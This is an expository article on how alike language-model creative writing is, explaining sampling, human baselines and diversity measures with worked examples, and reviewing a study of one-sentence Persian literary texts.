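# Sameness in Creative Writing by Language Models: What One-Line Prompts Produce and Whether It Resembles Spontaneous Human Writing

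## One-line requests, chatbots and spontaneous human writing

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that have learned from very large amounts of text to write new text a word at a time. They will write a poem, a metaphor or a short story from a one-line request, and a single answer often reads as if a person could have written it. But when researchers collect hundreds of answers to one request, the same words, images and plots tend to recur, even across models from different companies. Experiments can test how strong that tendency is and whether people who write quickly on the same topic produce much more varied work.

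In the newsletter Beautiful Minds, the psychologist Scott Barry Kaufman describes asking Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for the most creative sentence it could write. Claude wrote about a woman who kept her childhood "in a jar of fireflies". When Kaufman asked for the most creative sentence in human history, it wrote about a universe that wrote itself into being "one lonely word at a time". Kaufman thought both sentences were trite and the second was worse. Some readers then tried the request themselves. One got a long sentence about consciousness that also mentioned the universe. Another disliked Claude's first two answers, asked it to give itself a constraint, and received instructions for assembling longing that begin with removing a chair from the kitchen table. A third reader said they liked the fireflies sentence.

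The exchange is only a few sentences long, and Kaufman's explanation, that the model tends toward the average of what sounds profound, is a guess about the mechanism. Still, it is a small example of what the experiments examine on a large scale. The request is short and has no examples, and the wording of the answer changes from one try to the next, but the universe comes up twice.

### How a chatbot produces a sentence

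A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Tokens are words and pieces of words. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until it draws a special token that marks the end. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) calls this procedure ancestral sampling. Each token changes the probabilities of the tokens after it, so two runs of the same prompt can diverge at the third word and produce different sentences.

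Developers often adjust the probabilities before the draw. The best-known adjustment is temperature, written T. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "The sun is shining and the sky is" and, for simplicity, that only three words could follow.

| Next word | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| blue | 96.2% | 80% | 59.4% |
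| clear | 3.4% | 15% | 25.7% |
| chartreuse | 0.4% | 5% | 14.9% |

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. Lower values make the most likely word even more likely, and higher values raise the chances of unlikely words. The unfinished sentence comes from *Effect of Temperature*, a New York University help page whose sample completions at a temperature of 2.0 include "listening to old radio static" as well as the ordinary "blue".

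Top-p sampling, or nucleus sampling, takes the smallest set of most likely words whose probabilities together exceed a threshold p and draws only from that set. In the middle column of the table, "blue" and "clear" together reach 95%, so a threshold of p = 0.9 excludes "chartreuse". (Top-k sampling, an older method, keeps a fixed number k of the most likely words, regardless of how the probability is spread.) Ari Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019) because existing methods didn't match human writing. Methods that stick to the most likely words produced text that was more predictable than human text and poorer in vocabulary, while unrestricted sampling produced text that was less predictable than human text, and worse. With a suitable p, the generated text matched human text in average predictability. This measure is calculated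 word by word, so a hundred stories could match human text on it and still share one plot.

A University of New Mexico guide gives 0.7 as the default temperature in most applications, while Anthropic's documentation for its programming library lists 1.0 and adds that even 0.0 does not make the answers fully repeatable. For the newest models, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to leave out temperature, top-p and top-k, and OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells them to remove temperature and top-p whenever the model reasons before it answers. Experiments that vary temperature therefore describe the models of their time, and developers who build on the leading models of late 2026 mostly cannot use temperature as a remedy.

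A base model has learned only to continue text, so when given a request in ordinary language, it generally continues the text instead of answering. Post-training on example answers, human preferences and rewards turns it into a chatbot, but often narrows the range of what it writes.

### The zero-shot prompt

A zero-shot prompt states the task without giving the model examples to imitate, while a few-shot prompt includes some. In *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Persian in Zero-Shot and Few-Shot Learning* (2025), the zero-shot prompt for one task is just a question about whether a sentence is positive, negative or neutral, and the few-shot prompt puts five solved cases before the question. When the task is sorting sentences, solved cases make clear what the researcher wants. For a poem, they would also supply words, images and a tone to copy, which would make it hard to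 separate the model's habits from those of the examples. Researchers who want to know what a model writes by default therefore leave the examples out.

In *A Confederacy of Models*, Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams (2023) asked 12 chatbots for an epic account of single combat between Ignatius J. Reilly and a pterodactyl. Reilly is the hero of John Kennedy Toole's comic novel *A Confederacy of Dunces*, and the prompt called for Toole's style. The researchers invented the scene and kept it off the internet so that no model could have been trained on the story. They gave each model the prompt five times, each time in a new session. Kaufman's second request, by contrast, seems to have followed the first in the same chat, so the jar of fireflies was probably in the text Claude was continuing. Five creative writing students each wrote a story to the same prompt. Ten other raters, also creative writing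 students, then marked the stories out of 100 without knowing who or what had written them.

Stories by ChatGPT with GPT-4 averaged 80.2 points, Claude's 74.4 and the students' 70.1. The students scored highest for originality, with 8.0 out of 10 against 7.6 for GPT-4. The samples were small, and the overall scores of the students and the six best models did not differ significantly. The result was still striking for 2023, because the models had received no examples or carefully engineered prompt.

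The other reason for using zero-shot prompts is that they resemble what people type, but this is only partly true. In *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), fiction accounts for 34% of the conversations in WildChat, a public log of anonymized chatbot use. That count includes roleplay and erotica, and a few enthusiasts produce most of it. When each user contributes only one conversation, the share falls to 7.1%. Writing is also the largest topic in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026), another analysis of WildChat, but about 71% of those writing conversations concern work. People who generate fiction over hundreds of conversations presumably steer it as they go, so a one-line prompt with no follow-up is closer to a casual request for a birthday poem or a bedtime story than to what they do.

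### Finding spontaneous human writing

Spontaneous writing is text that a person produces in one go, on request or on impulse, without planning or revision. It is the natural human counterpart of a zero-shot answer, and some researchers make the comparison explicitly. Tourajmehr, Modarres and Yaghoobzadeh (2025), in *Evaluating the Creativity of LLMs in Persian Literary Text Generation*, chose a prompt for one literary sentence on a given topic in order to "simulate spontaneous human-like text production". People seldom keep what they write this way, and almost never publish it labelled as a first draft, so researchers have to use substitutes.

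Texts posted online are the easiest human writing to collect. Tourajmehr and colleagues collected 4,371 of them in Persian, mostly by amateurs and about 26 words long on average. Such texts are short and heartfelt, which suits a comparison with spontaneous writing, but people chose which ones to post and may have revised them or half remembered them from a poet. The researchers then selected again, giving priority to texts with at least one rhetorical device, such as a simile or hyperbole. None of the writers was answering the prompt that the models received.

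Paid participants all answer the same prompt, and the researcher can fix the length and the time allowed. In that respect their answers come closest to spontaneous writing on request. But their only reason to write is the fee. Somebody with little to say about longing will write something adequate and move on to the next question, so the answers may be duller, or more alike, than what the same people would write on a subject they cared about. Since late 2022, some participants may also have had a chatbot answer for them.

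Forum stories lie somewhere in between. On Reddit, users post story ideas and others write them up, so one prompt draws stories from several people who write because they enjoy it. But they choose their prompts, take as long as they please, revise, and write for an audience that votes. Recent stories may also be partly machine-written. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) ran a detector of machine-written text over 318,490 Reddit stories from January 2018 to November 2024. The monthly share of flagged stories helped predict later falls in how much the stories varied in the complexity of their writing. The statistical model uses the previous 20 months in a series of only 83, so the link is weak evidence of cause. It is still reason enough to prefer stories from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 as a human baseline (the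 human texts a study compares with the models' texts).

The choice of human writers for comparison can reverse a result. The students who wrote about the pterodactyl had volunteered and had studied Toole's style beforehand, so their stories were competent but hardly spontaneous. In the same year Tuhin Chakrabarty and colleagues compared chatbots with authors published in the *New Yorker*, and the chatbots did clearly worse. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams attributed the difference mainly to those authors' standing, and to their having written freely while the models had to follow the authors' plots.

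Calling a model's writing spontaneous has also become doubtful. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 determines when and how much it reasons before answering, and that users cannot turn this off. A one-line request to such a model may therefore produce something closer to a considered draft than to a first thought.

### One text and many

Model writing can resemble human writing in two senses. A reader who sees one text may take it for a person's, or a hundred texts may differ from one another as much as texts by a hundred people would. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the other. If a model writes a graceful sentence about fireflies every time someone asks it for a sentence about childhood, each sentence may convince its reader, and only a person who sees fifty of them will notice the repetition. Conversely, a model at a very high temperature can produce a hundred wildly different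 texts that no one would mistake for human work.

Most of the early evidence concerns single texts. Gómez-Rodríguez and Williams cite a 2021 experiment in which Elizabeth Clark and colleagues found that readers could not reliably tell a model's stories from a person's. Raters in the pterodactyl study also judged stories one at a time. Each rater read 13 stories, one from each model and one by a student, so none could compare two stories by the same model. GPT-4's scores varied less than the students', with a standard deviation of 7.3 points against 17.4, but its five stories could have received similar scores whether they described different fights or the same one.

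Kaufman, again in Beautiful Minds, pasted three of Claude's sentences into the detector Pangram, which classed the passage as wholly AI-generated. This result does not settle the matter either, because a program may pick up regularities across three sentences that a reader of one sentence would miss.

Quality is separate from both. The reader who liked the fireflies was not wrong about variety, since a collection can be excellent and monotonous at once. Originality is harder to classify. Kaufman follows the creativity researcher E. Paul Torrance in defining it as the statistical rarity of an idea, which depends on what everybody else has written. A judge can tell from one story whether it feels fresh, but needs to read the others to tell whether its idea is rare. High marks for creativity therefore do not show that a model's answers vary. The University of Toronto's *AI more creative than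 most* describes a word-association test on which ChatGPT with GPT-4 scored above the average person, though well below the most creative people. A model could do that with much the same list of words each time.

Homogeneity is the degree to which the texts in a collection resemble one another. Dhingra (2026) argues in *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* that its value depends on the task, since everyone who asks for the capital of France should get the same answer, but people who ask for a story should get different ones. Sameness also affects what people write with a model's help. Sourati and colleagues found that the variance in writing complexity fell by 21–50% when models polished people's texts.

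Dhingra distinguishes two kinds of sameness in what models write by themselves. Within-model sameness is similarity among one model's many answers to the same prompt. A regular user may come to notice it, and OpenAI warns developers that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions". Across-model sameness is similarity among different models' answers to the same prompt. It is harder for any one person to notice, and switching to another company's chatbot does little to reduce it.

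## How sameness of words and ideas is measured

Suppose that a chatbot compares hope to a light in 80% of its one-sentence answers to some prompt, and that people answering the same prompt do so 30% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) One sentence with the image is weak evidence of where it came from. The model is 0.8/0.3 times as likely to produce it, which gives odds of about 2.7 to 1, and plenty of people would have written it too. Ten sentences from the same kind of source are much more telling. If eight of them have the image, each of the eight multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.3. The other two each multiply the odds by 0.2/0.7, because a sentence without the image more probably comes from a person:

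(0.8/0.3)⁸ × (0.2/0.7)² ≈ 209

The collection favours the model by about 209 to 1. If only three of the ten sentences had used the image, it would favour people by about 340 to 1. Multiplying is valid only if the sentences are independent, so each answer has to come from a new chat.

The calculation also assumes that somebody has decided which sentences contain "the image", and most of the difficulty in measuring sameness lies there. Three sentences make a small test:

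- Hope is a light in the dark.
- Hope is a star in the night.
- Hope is a kettle filled for two.

Most readers would say the light and the star are nearly the same idea and the kettle is a different one. A measure of thematic sameness should match that judgment.

### Shared words

The simplest approach compares vocabularies. For each text, list the distinct content words, leaving out "is", "a", "the" and the like. Then divide the number of words on both lists by the number on either. This is the Jaccard similarity:

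J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The light sentence has the content words *hope*, *light* and *dark*, and the star sentence has *hope*, *star* and *night*. They share one of five distinct words, so J = 0.20. The kettle sentence has *hope*, *kettle*, *filled* and *two*, and shares one of six distinct words with the light sentence, so J = 0.17. This small difference comes from the kettle sentence's extra content word and has nothing to do with meaning. If the sentence were shortened to "Hope is a kettle for two", it would also score 0.20.

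To score a collection of n texts, researchers average J over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which gives 0.18 for the three hope sentences. Matthews and Hamilton (2026), in *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, applied this average to more than a million machine-written poems. They also computed it for five million randomly chosen pairs of poems, because a score like 0.18 means little without knowing how unrelated poems score. Jaccard similarity ignores word order and how often a word occurs, and it treats synonyms as unrelated, so it detects repeated words well but is a poor test for repeated ideas.

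A variant compares runs of characters instead of words. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* (Davey, Adelöw and colleagues, 2026) uses four-character runs because its 13 languages include Chinese and Japanese, which put no spaces between words. On the hope sentences, the light and the star score 0.37, and the light and the kettle score 0.16. This order is right, but it results from spelling and grammar. The light and the star have only six more runs in common than the light and the kettle do. Five of those come from the phrase "in the", and the sixth is "ight", which *light* and *night* share.

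### Repeated word sequences

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. The share of unique n-grams is the number of different n-grams in a collection divided by the total number, so a lower share means more repetition. *Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (Shaib et al., 2024) describes a common score that adds the shares for runs of one, two, three and four words, so its maximum is 4. The results for the hope pairs, with n-grams counted within sentences, are as follows.

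| Length of run | Light and star | Light and kettle |
|---|---|---|
| 1 word | 9 of 14 (0.64) | 11 of 14 (0.79) |
| 2 words | 9 of 12 (0.75) | 10 of 12 (0.83) |
| 3 words | 9 of 10 (0.90) | 9 of 10 (0.90) |
| 4 words | 8 of 8 (1.00) | 8 of 8 (1.00) |
| Sum | 3.29 | 3.52 |

Again, "in the" accounts for the whole difference. The measure is good at catching stock phrases, such as an opening that a model uses for hundreds of poems. It can also be adapted to grammar. Shaib and colleagues replaced each word with its part of speech and measured how far a file-compression program could shrink the result, since repetitive text compresses well. On news summaries, this score showed more differences between journalists and models than any other they tried. It would detect the "noun is a noun" pattern that opens all three hope sentences.

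Unlike Jaccard similarity, the share of unique n-grams falls as a collection grows, whatever the texts are like. The light sentence alone has seven different words out of seven, a share of 1.00. Adding the kettle sentence brings the share down to 0.79, and adding the star sentence brings it to 0.62. For every prompt, Davey and colleagues had 50 answers from each model and only about three from people. A pooled share would have made the models look repetitive even if they were not, so the researchers averaged over pairs instead. The size of the collection affects how noisy that average is, but does not push it up or down.

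### Embeddings and cosine similarity

An embedding turns a text into a list of numbers, computed by a model trained to give similar lists to similar texts. The usual comparison is the cosine of the angle between two lists, x and y:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the products, and the bottom line divides by the product of their lengths. Real embeddings have hundreds of numbers or more, but two are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose an embedding model assigned (4, 3) to the light sentence, (3, 4) to the star and (0, 5) to the kettle. Each list has length 5. The cosine is (12 + 12)/25 = 0.96 for the light and the star, 15/25 = 0.60 for the light and the kettle, and 20/25 = 0.80 for the star and the kettle, so the mean pairwise cosine of the collection is 0.79. With suitable embeddings, cosine similarity can separate ideas that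 share no words, and most of the recent claims about sameness depend on it.

An average cosine similarity of 0.8 does not mean that texts are 80% alike. Two answers to one prompt share a topic, a format and a tone, so their cosine similarity is well above zero even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) put this baseline at about 0.7 for the responses they examined.

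The average also doesn't show how the texts in a collection are distributed. Suppose that texts with the same theme have a cosine of 0.9 and texts with different themes have a cosine of 0.7. In a large collection with ten equally common themes, one pair in ten shares a theme, and the mean is 0.72. With fifty equally common themes, the mean is 0.704, so having five times as many themes lowers it by only 0.016. Schaeffer and colleagues also point out that a collection with one dominant image and some rare ones can have the same mean as a collection of uniformly mild rephrasings.

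In *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings*, Su, Wegmann and colleagues (2026) tested 21 embedding-based measures of diversity. They separated diversity into variety (how many categories there are), balance (how evenly the texts fall into them) and disparity (how unlike the categories are). A collection about hope could have many images and still have low disparity if they were all lamps, stars and candles. The researchers built series of datasets, each with 10,000 items, in which only one component changed, and checked whether the measures put the datasets in the right order. Mean pairwise distance, which is one minus the mean cosine similarity, did well on artificial data, but on Wikipedia sentences its average correlation with the correct order fell to about half. Graph Entropy, which first links the texts into a network, did best at 0.88.

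Their first recommendation is "Do not use Mean Pairwise Distance". The evidence is a little weaker than the advice suggests, because the same measure did reasonably well on variety and balance with a different embedding model. The test also used single encyclopedia sentences, whose topics are much further apart than those of fifty answers to one creative prompt would be. Even so, a small difference in mean cosine between two models is weak evidence that one of them produces more ideas.

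### Themes and the effective number

A more direct method is to label each text with its theme and count the labels. A person or a language model would probably give the light and the star the same label, such as "light in darkness", and the kettle a different one, which is a distinction word overlap could not make.

Counting labels is not enough, because a theme that turns up once in a thousand texts would count as much as one that fills half the collection. Ecologists have the same problem with species. Their solution begins with Shannon entropy, where pᵢ is the share of theme i and ln is the natural logarithm:

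H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

Entropy measures how uncertain one would be about the theme of a text drawn at random. Jost (2006), in *Entropy and diversity*, explains why entropy should not itself be used as the measure of diversity. A community of sixteen equally common species is twice as diverse as one of eight, but with logarithms to base 2 their entropies are 4 and 3. The exponential of entropy, D = exp(H) with H in natural logarithms, gives the effective number of species, which is 16 for the larger community and 8 for the smaller. This number doubles whenever every species splits into two equal halves.

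In a set of ten sentences about hope, eight might use light in darkness, one a kettle and one a garden. The shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is 0.179 + 0.230 + 0.230 = 0.639, and exp(0.639) is about 1.9. The set has three themes but is about as diverse as one with two equally common themes. Jost's general formula has a setting for how much weight rare themes receive. One setting counts the themes and gives 3, and another favours the most common theme and gives 1.5.

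Two collections can have the same effective number even if their themes are distributed differently. The three original hope sentences have theme shares of 67% and 33%, and their effective number is also 1.9, although the most common theme in the other collection has 80% of the sentences. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore report the effective number together with the share of the most common theme.

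The weakness of this measure is that it depends on how themes are labelled. If "star" and "light" count as separate themes, the three sentences have an effective number of 3. No formula can determine whether they should count separately. *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* (Rios-Sialer, 2026) argues that this depends on which differences matter to the people asking. Automatic labelling also introduces errors. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues, 2026) used 105 keywords to sort uses for a plastic bottle into ten categories, placing each idea in the first category whose keyword it contained. This method is quick and repeatable, but a similar list with "dark" under light imagery would wrongly put a sentence about a kettle in a dark kitchen in that category.

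The Vendi Score computes an effective number directly from the similarities between texts, without labels. It puts the similarities of all pairs in a square table and divides each entry by the number of texts. The table's eigenvalues, which add up to 1, then replace the theme shares in the entropy formula. For two texts with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. With the invented cosines above, the light and the star count as 1.10 effective texts, and the light and the kettle as 1.65.

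*Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (Vega-Barbas, Mora-Valenciano and colleagues, 2026) applied the score to interpretations of psychotherapy cases. Sixteen models together produced the equivalent of 1.69 distinct interpretations, compared with 1.43 for repeated answers by one model. The prompt fixed the sections and length of every answer, and the temperature was a low 0.4, which may have made the answers more alike. The study included no interpretations by therapists, so it is unclear what sixteen people would have scored.

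### Measuring which topics disappear

All these measures reduce a collection to one number, which cannot tell anyone what has gone missing. Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026), in *Narrowing the Horizon*, a paper from September 2026, proposed a method based on keywords that does. They asked 29 models for solutions to climate change, using 64 wordings of the question and 50 answers to each. GPT-5-mini then extracted keywords from the answers, so that the comparison would depend less on phrasing. For each model and wording, the researchers pooled the keywords and calculated

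spread = the mean of (1 − cosine) over all pairs of keywords

The pool includes repeated keywords, so a model that writes "solar power" in every answer gets a low spread. For the hope sentences, the calculation would include *light*, *star* and *kettle* but not the "Hope is a" before them.

The second part of the method sorts the keywords into topics. The researchers clustered 12,000 of them, corrected and named the clusters by hand, and assigned the rest to the nearest labelled keywords. This produced 48 topics, and 89% of the assignments were correct in a manual check. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate how much more or less often each topic appeared after post-training, allowing for differences between model families and between wordings. Renewable energy appeared much more often, while alternative economic systems appeared less often.

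*Narrowing the Horizon* describes renewable energy as nearly 50 times more likely to appear in the answers of large post-trained models than in those of small base models. The figure is a ratio of odds, which is easy to misread as a ratio of frequencies. If a topic appeared in 20% of a base model's answers, multiplying its odds by 45 would bring it to about 92%, between four and five times as often. The method could also be used on creative writing, with images or settings in place of climate policies, but someone would have to build a new list of topics.

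### Length, style and broken text

Longer texts repeat themselves more, which distorts most measures of wording. Shaib and colleagues scored a sample of news articles averaging 452 words, then scored only the first three sentences of each, about 76 words. On the n-gram score, which has a maximum of 4, the full articles got 2.64 and the openings 3.04. The writers and subjects were the same, so length is the obvious explanation. Originality scores can have the opposite bias. Haase and colleagues found that an automatic scorer tended to give longer ideas higher marks, with a correlation of 0.35.

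A crude way to control for length is to cut every text to the same size. In the experiment by Davey and colleagues, models wrote 2,337 characters on average and people wrote 585. When the researchers cut all the answers to 500 characters, the gap between models and people in four-character overlap only fell from 0.141 to 0.138, so the difference in length explains very little of it. This method works less well for stories, because it compares only their openings.

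Style is harder to remove, because embeddings respond to tone and sentence structure as well as to content, and nobody knows in what proportion. If a model writes every sentence about hope in the same quiet tone and present tense, the cosine similarities between them will rise even when the images differ. *Evidence Against LLM Homogenization in Creative Writing*, a student class project by Ghods, Liu and colleagues, describes two partial remedies. One is to have a language model reduce each text to its key points and compare those, so that everything compared is in the same style. The other is to compute embeddings for sentences, paragraphs and whole texts, on the reasoning that style affects all three while plot appears only in the longer ones. Neither has strong support yet. A summarizing model may well drop the unusual details that made a story different, and the students warn that their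 results are better evidence of flaws in the metrics than of how alike the texts are.

Ideas are easier to separate from wording in mathematics, where two solutions can take different approaches to the same problem. *Are We Measuring Strategy or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that n-gram and cosine measures detected coarse surface differences but not differences in approach, and that changing the embedding model did not help. Literary ideas are probably no easier to detect than mathematical ones, but this is only an analogy.

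Schaeffer and colleagues argue that nobody has validated any measure of semantic sameness on the kinds of prompts and numbers of answers that researchers now use. They propose collecting human judgments of similarity and checking which measure matches them best. A smaller experiment of this kind in 2021 found that cosine similarity was the best automatic measure of content but still did worse than human raters. Until a larger one exists, some researchers use several measures rather than rely on one. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) specified its measures in advance, which also prevents anyone from choosing the one that gives the most interesting result.

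None of these measures distinguishes variety from nonsense. Davey and colleagues found that some very small models appeared highly diverse in Japanese and Basque. When they read the answers, they found incoherent strings of characters that had little in common. Any finding that a model or a setting increases diversity therefore needs a check that the text still makes sense.

Plots of embeddings can mislead in a different way. To draw hundreds of dimensions on a page, researchers commonly use principal component analysis to find the directions in which the texts vary most, then plot the top two. In the plots by Davey and colleagues, each of the two directions accounts for only 5–10% of the variation, so at least 80% is missing. In the metaphors that Schaeffer and colleagues collected, the top two directions captured 25–41% of the variation, and it took 60 to 110 directions to reach 90%. Texts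 that overlap in such a plot may be far apart in the dimensions it leaves out, so the plot can suggest where to look for clusters but cannot establish how many there are.

### Comparing a model with people

Effective numbers are also hard to compare between collections of different sizes. Three people can produce at most three themes, while fifty answers by a model could produce fifty. Drawing samples of equal size helps, but *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) shows that this can still understate the difference between two sources, because a small sample may contain nearly everything in a repetitive source but only a fraction of what is in a varied one.

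Wright and colleagues address this by estimating coverage, the probability that the next item belongs to a category already seen. The estimate depends mainly on how many categories have appeared exactly once. In the ten imaginary sentences about hope, two themes, the kettle and the garden, appeared exactly once, and none appeared exactly twice. The formula then reduces to 1 − 2/10 = 0.8, so the next sentence would have about a one-in-five chance of bringing a new theme. Wright and colleagues cut every sample down to the lowest coverage reached by any sample before comparing the effective numbers.

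The last difficulty is choosing which answers to compare. Many experiments compare repeated answers by one model with answers by different people, so one set has a single source and the other has many. *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind* reports a mean cosine of 0.857 between two answers by the same model and 0.657 between two answers by different people, a gap of 0.200. When the two answers came from different models, the mean was 0.750 and the gap fell to 0.093, so more than half of the original gap came from asking the same model again.

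Davey and colleagues defend the unequal comparison by arguing that people who would once have heard from many others now consult the same chatbot, so what matters is how similar its answers are across users. That is a good argument when the question is how a popular chatbot affects what people read, but it does not show that a model is less inventive than a person. Showing that would require many answers from one person, and a person asked for fifty sentences about hope would remember the earlier ones while writing each new one.

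Researchers can also prompt one model to write as many different people. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026), an experiment on metaphors, paired each human writer with a model instructed to take on that writer's age, education, native language, politics and other characteristics. The researchers then compared each metaphor with the average embedding of all the others in its group. Pairing makes the two groups equal in size and gives the model's output a source of variation, though a list of characteristics covers much less than what a person draws on when writing a sentence about hope.

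## One-sentence literary texts in Persian

Most research on machine-written literature concerns poems and stories in English, but Tourajmehr and colleagues studied single sentences in Persian. They prompted models in Persian to "Write a literary text in one sentence about {Topic}", where the topic was love, longing, friendship, hope or despair. They thought this would simulate spontaneous writing because native speakers produce literary expressions intuitively in much the same way. If they are right, researchers can directly compare the variety of a model's answers with the variety of what people write spontaneously.

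The researchers gathered 4,371 human texts from Persian websites and blogs into a collection called CPers, for Creativity in Persian. It covers 20 topics, including mothers, fathers, birthdays, the four seasons, the Persian New Year and Yalda Night, which celebrates the longest night of the year. For the experiment, they took 100 texts on the five themes.

Six models wrote sentences on the same themes at a temperature of 1: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-V3, DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemma 3, and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. DeepSeek-R1 generates reasoning before its answer.

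### Scores on four dimensions

The ratings follow the Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking, which E. Paul Torrance published in 1966 to measure creativity in people. Tourajmehr and colleagues wrote three questions for each of the tests' four dimensions, with answers on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Dimension | Subjects of the three questions |
|---|---|
| Originality | Distance from cliché; likeness to famous sentences, poems or proverbs; use of at least one simile, metaphor, antithesis or hyperbole |
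| Fluency | Correct grammar; naturalness to a Persian reader; fitness for a literary text or conversation |
| Flexibility | Several ideas; a new perspective; different styles, such as irony or humour |
| Elaboration | Detail and varied vocabulary; a clear mental image; a specific feeling, conveyed well |

In Torrance's tests, fluency is the number of ideas a person produces. Ideas are hard to count in a single sentence, so the researchers instead judged fluency by grammar and naturalness. Each of the 12 questions is about one sentence, so the scores do not measure variety across sentences.

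Two people scored the 100 human texts and 100 sentences by GPT-3.5. The researchers then had GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet score the same texts to see whether a model could take over the rating. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the texts rather than disagreement between the raters. A value of 1 means perfect agreement.

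| Raters and texts | Originality | Fluency | Flexibility | Elaboration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, GPT-3.5 texts | 0.70 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| Two people, human texts | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| Claude and the people, GPT-3.5 texts | 0.46 | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| Claude and the people, human texts | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4o and the people, GPT-3.5 texts | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
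| GPT-4o and the people, human texts | 0.64 | −0.26 | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The researchers chose Claude as the judge. On average it agreed with the people more than GPT-4o did, but mostly because GPT-4o had a negative result for the fluency of human texts. On flexibility, GPT-4o was closer to the people for both kinds of text. A stronger reason for rejecting GPT-4o was that it tended to score model texts above human ones. Claude also had the advantage of not being one of the six models under test. However, the only machine-written sentences in this trial came from GPT-3.5, the oldest of the six, so Claude may not judge DeepSeek-R1's more ornate sentences as well.

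By Claude's scores, DeepSeek-R1 was the most creative model, with an average of 4.44 across the four dimensions and 4.91 for elaboration. GPT-4.1 scored 4.99 for fluency but relatively low for originality. Qwen2.5 scored well for originality (3.63) but had the lowest fluency score (2.51). One of its sentences about despair begins, in translation, "The constant oranges and the sun that rose from the horizon", which is not a cliché but is hard to understand.

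GPT-4.1's average fluency score of 4.99 is close to the maximum. With three questions for each of 100 sentences, this means that about three of the 300 answers fell a point short of full marks. The researchers repeated each experiment three times and got nearly the same averages, with standard deviations in the overall score from 0.006 for GPT-4.1 to 0.072 for DeepSeek-R1. It is unclear whether each run used new sentences or scored the same ones again. In either case, the small deviations show that the averages are repeatable, but they don't rule out a consistent bias in the judge.

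### How many sentences each model wrote

The study's evidence on sameness comes mainly from word counts in the sentences about hope. Interpreting these counts requires knowing how many sentences each model wrote, and the paper is inconsistent about this. According to its description of the prompt, each model wrote 100 sentences on each of the five themes, or 500 in total. Elsewhere the paper gives 100 texts per model, and it describes the published data as containing 600 model-written texts, 100 from each of six models.

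The word counts almost certainly come from the smaller number, 20 sentences. "Hope" occurs between 19 and 24 times in each model's sentences on that theme, as one would expect if each of 20 sentences named its topic about once. If there were 100 sentences, every model would have had to omit the word from roughly four-fifths of them. The researchers may have generated 500 sentences per model and analysed 100, which would reconcile the two statements.

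### Words about hope

The counts include a seventh model, QwQ, which is related to Qwen2.5 and reasons before answering. The table gives the five most common words for each source.

| Writer | "Hope" | Next four words |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14 | having 5, life 5, sky 3, gaze 3 |
| GPT-3.5 | 24 | heart 16, light 7, darkness 5, bright 4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | night 15, heart 11, dark 8, bright 6 |
| Gemma 3 | 20 | night 19, dark 17, light 17, star 12 |
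| Qwen2.5 | 23 | light 9, heart 8, darkness 6, life 5 |
| QwQ | 20 | darkness 7, light 6, black 4, sky 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20 | darkness 12, night 11, bird 9, sound 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 19 | dark 11, night 9, sunrise 8, sound 7 |

Tourajmehr and colleagues treat "hope" as one of the repeated words, but it was in the prompt, so its frequency is weak evidence of a model's imagination. Without it, the most common word in the human texts occurs 5 times, compared with 7 to 19 times for the most common word in each model's sentences. All seven models have "dark" or "darkness" in their top five, and all but DeepSeek-V3 have a word for light, such as "bright" or "sunrise". The human list has no word for either. Gemma 3 used "night" 19 times in what were probably 20 sentences, so unless it often repeated the word within a sentence, nearly all of its sentences about hope also mentioned night.

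This is the study's best evidence of sameness within and across models, though it is only a count of words. Up to 20 people wrote the human texts, while each model's sentences come from a single source, and the texts may also differ in length. The word "having" is ambiguous because one Persian expression for hoping is literally "to have hope". The researchers describe "sky" and "gaze" as signs of more varied and grounded imagery, but each word occurs only three times.

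They also suggest that reasoning makes a model's vocabulary less repetitive, but the evidence is thin. DeepSeek-R1 used "dark" 11 times, and DeepSeek-V3 used "darkness" 12 times. QwQ used "light" less often than Qwen2.5 but "darkness" slightly more often. Differences of one to three uses in 20 sentences could easily be due to chance.

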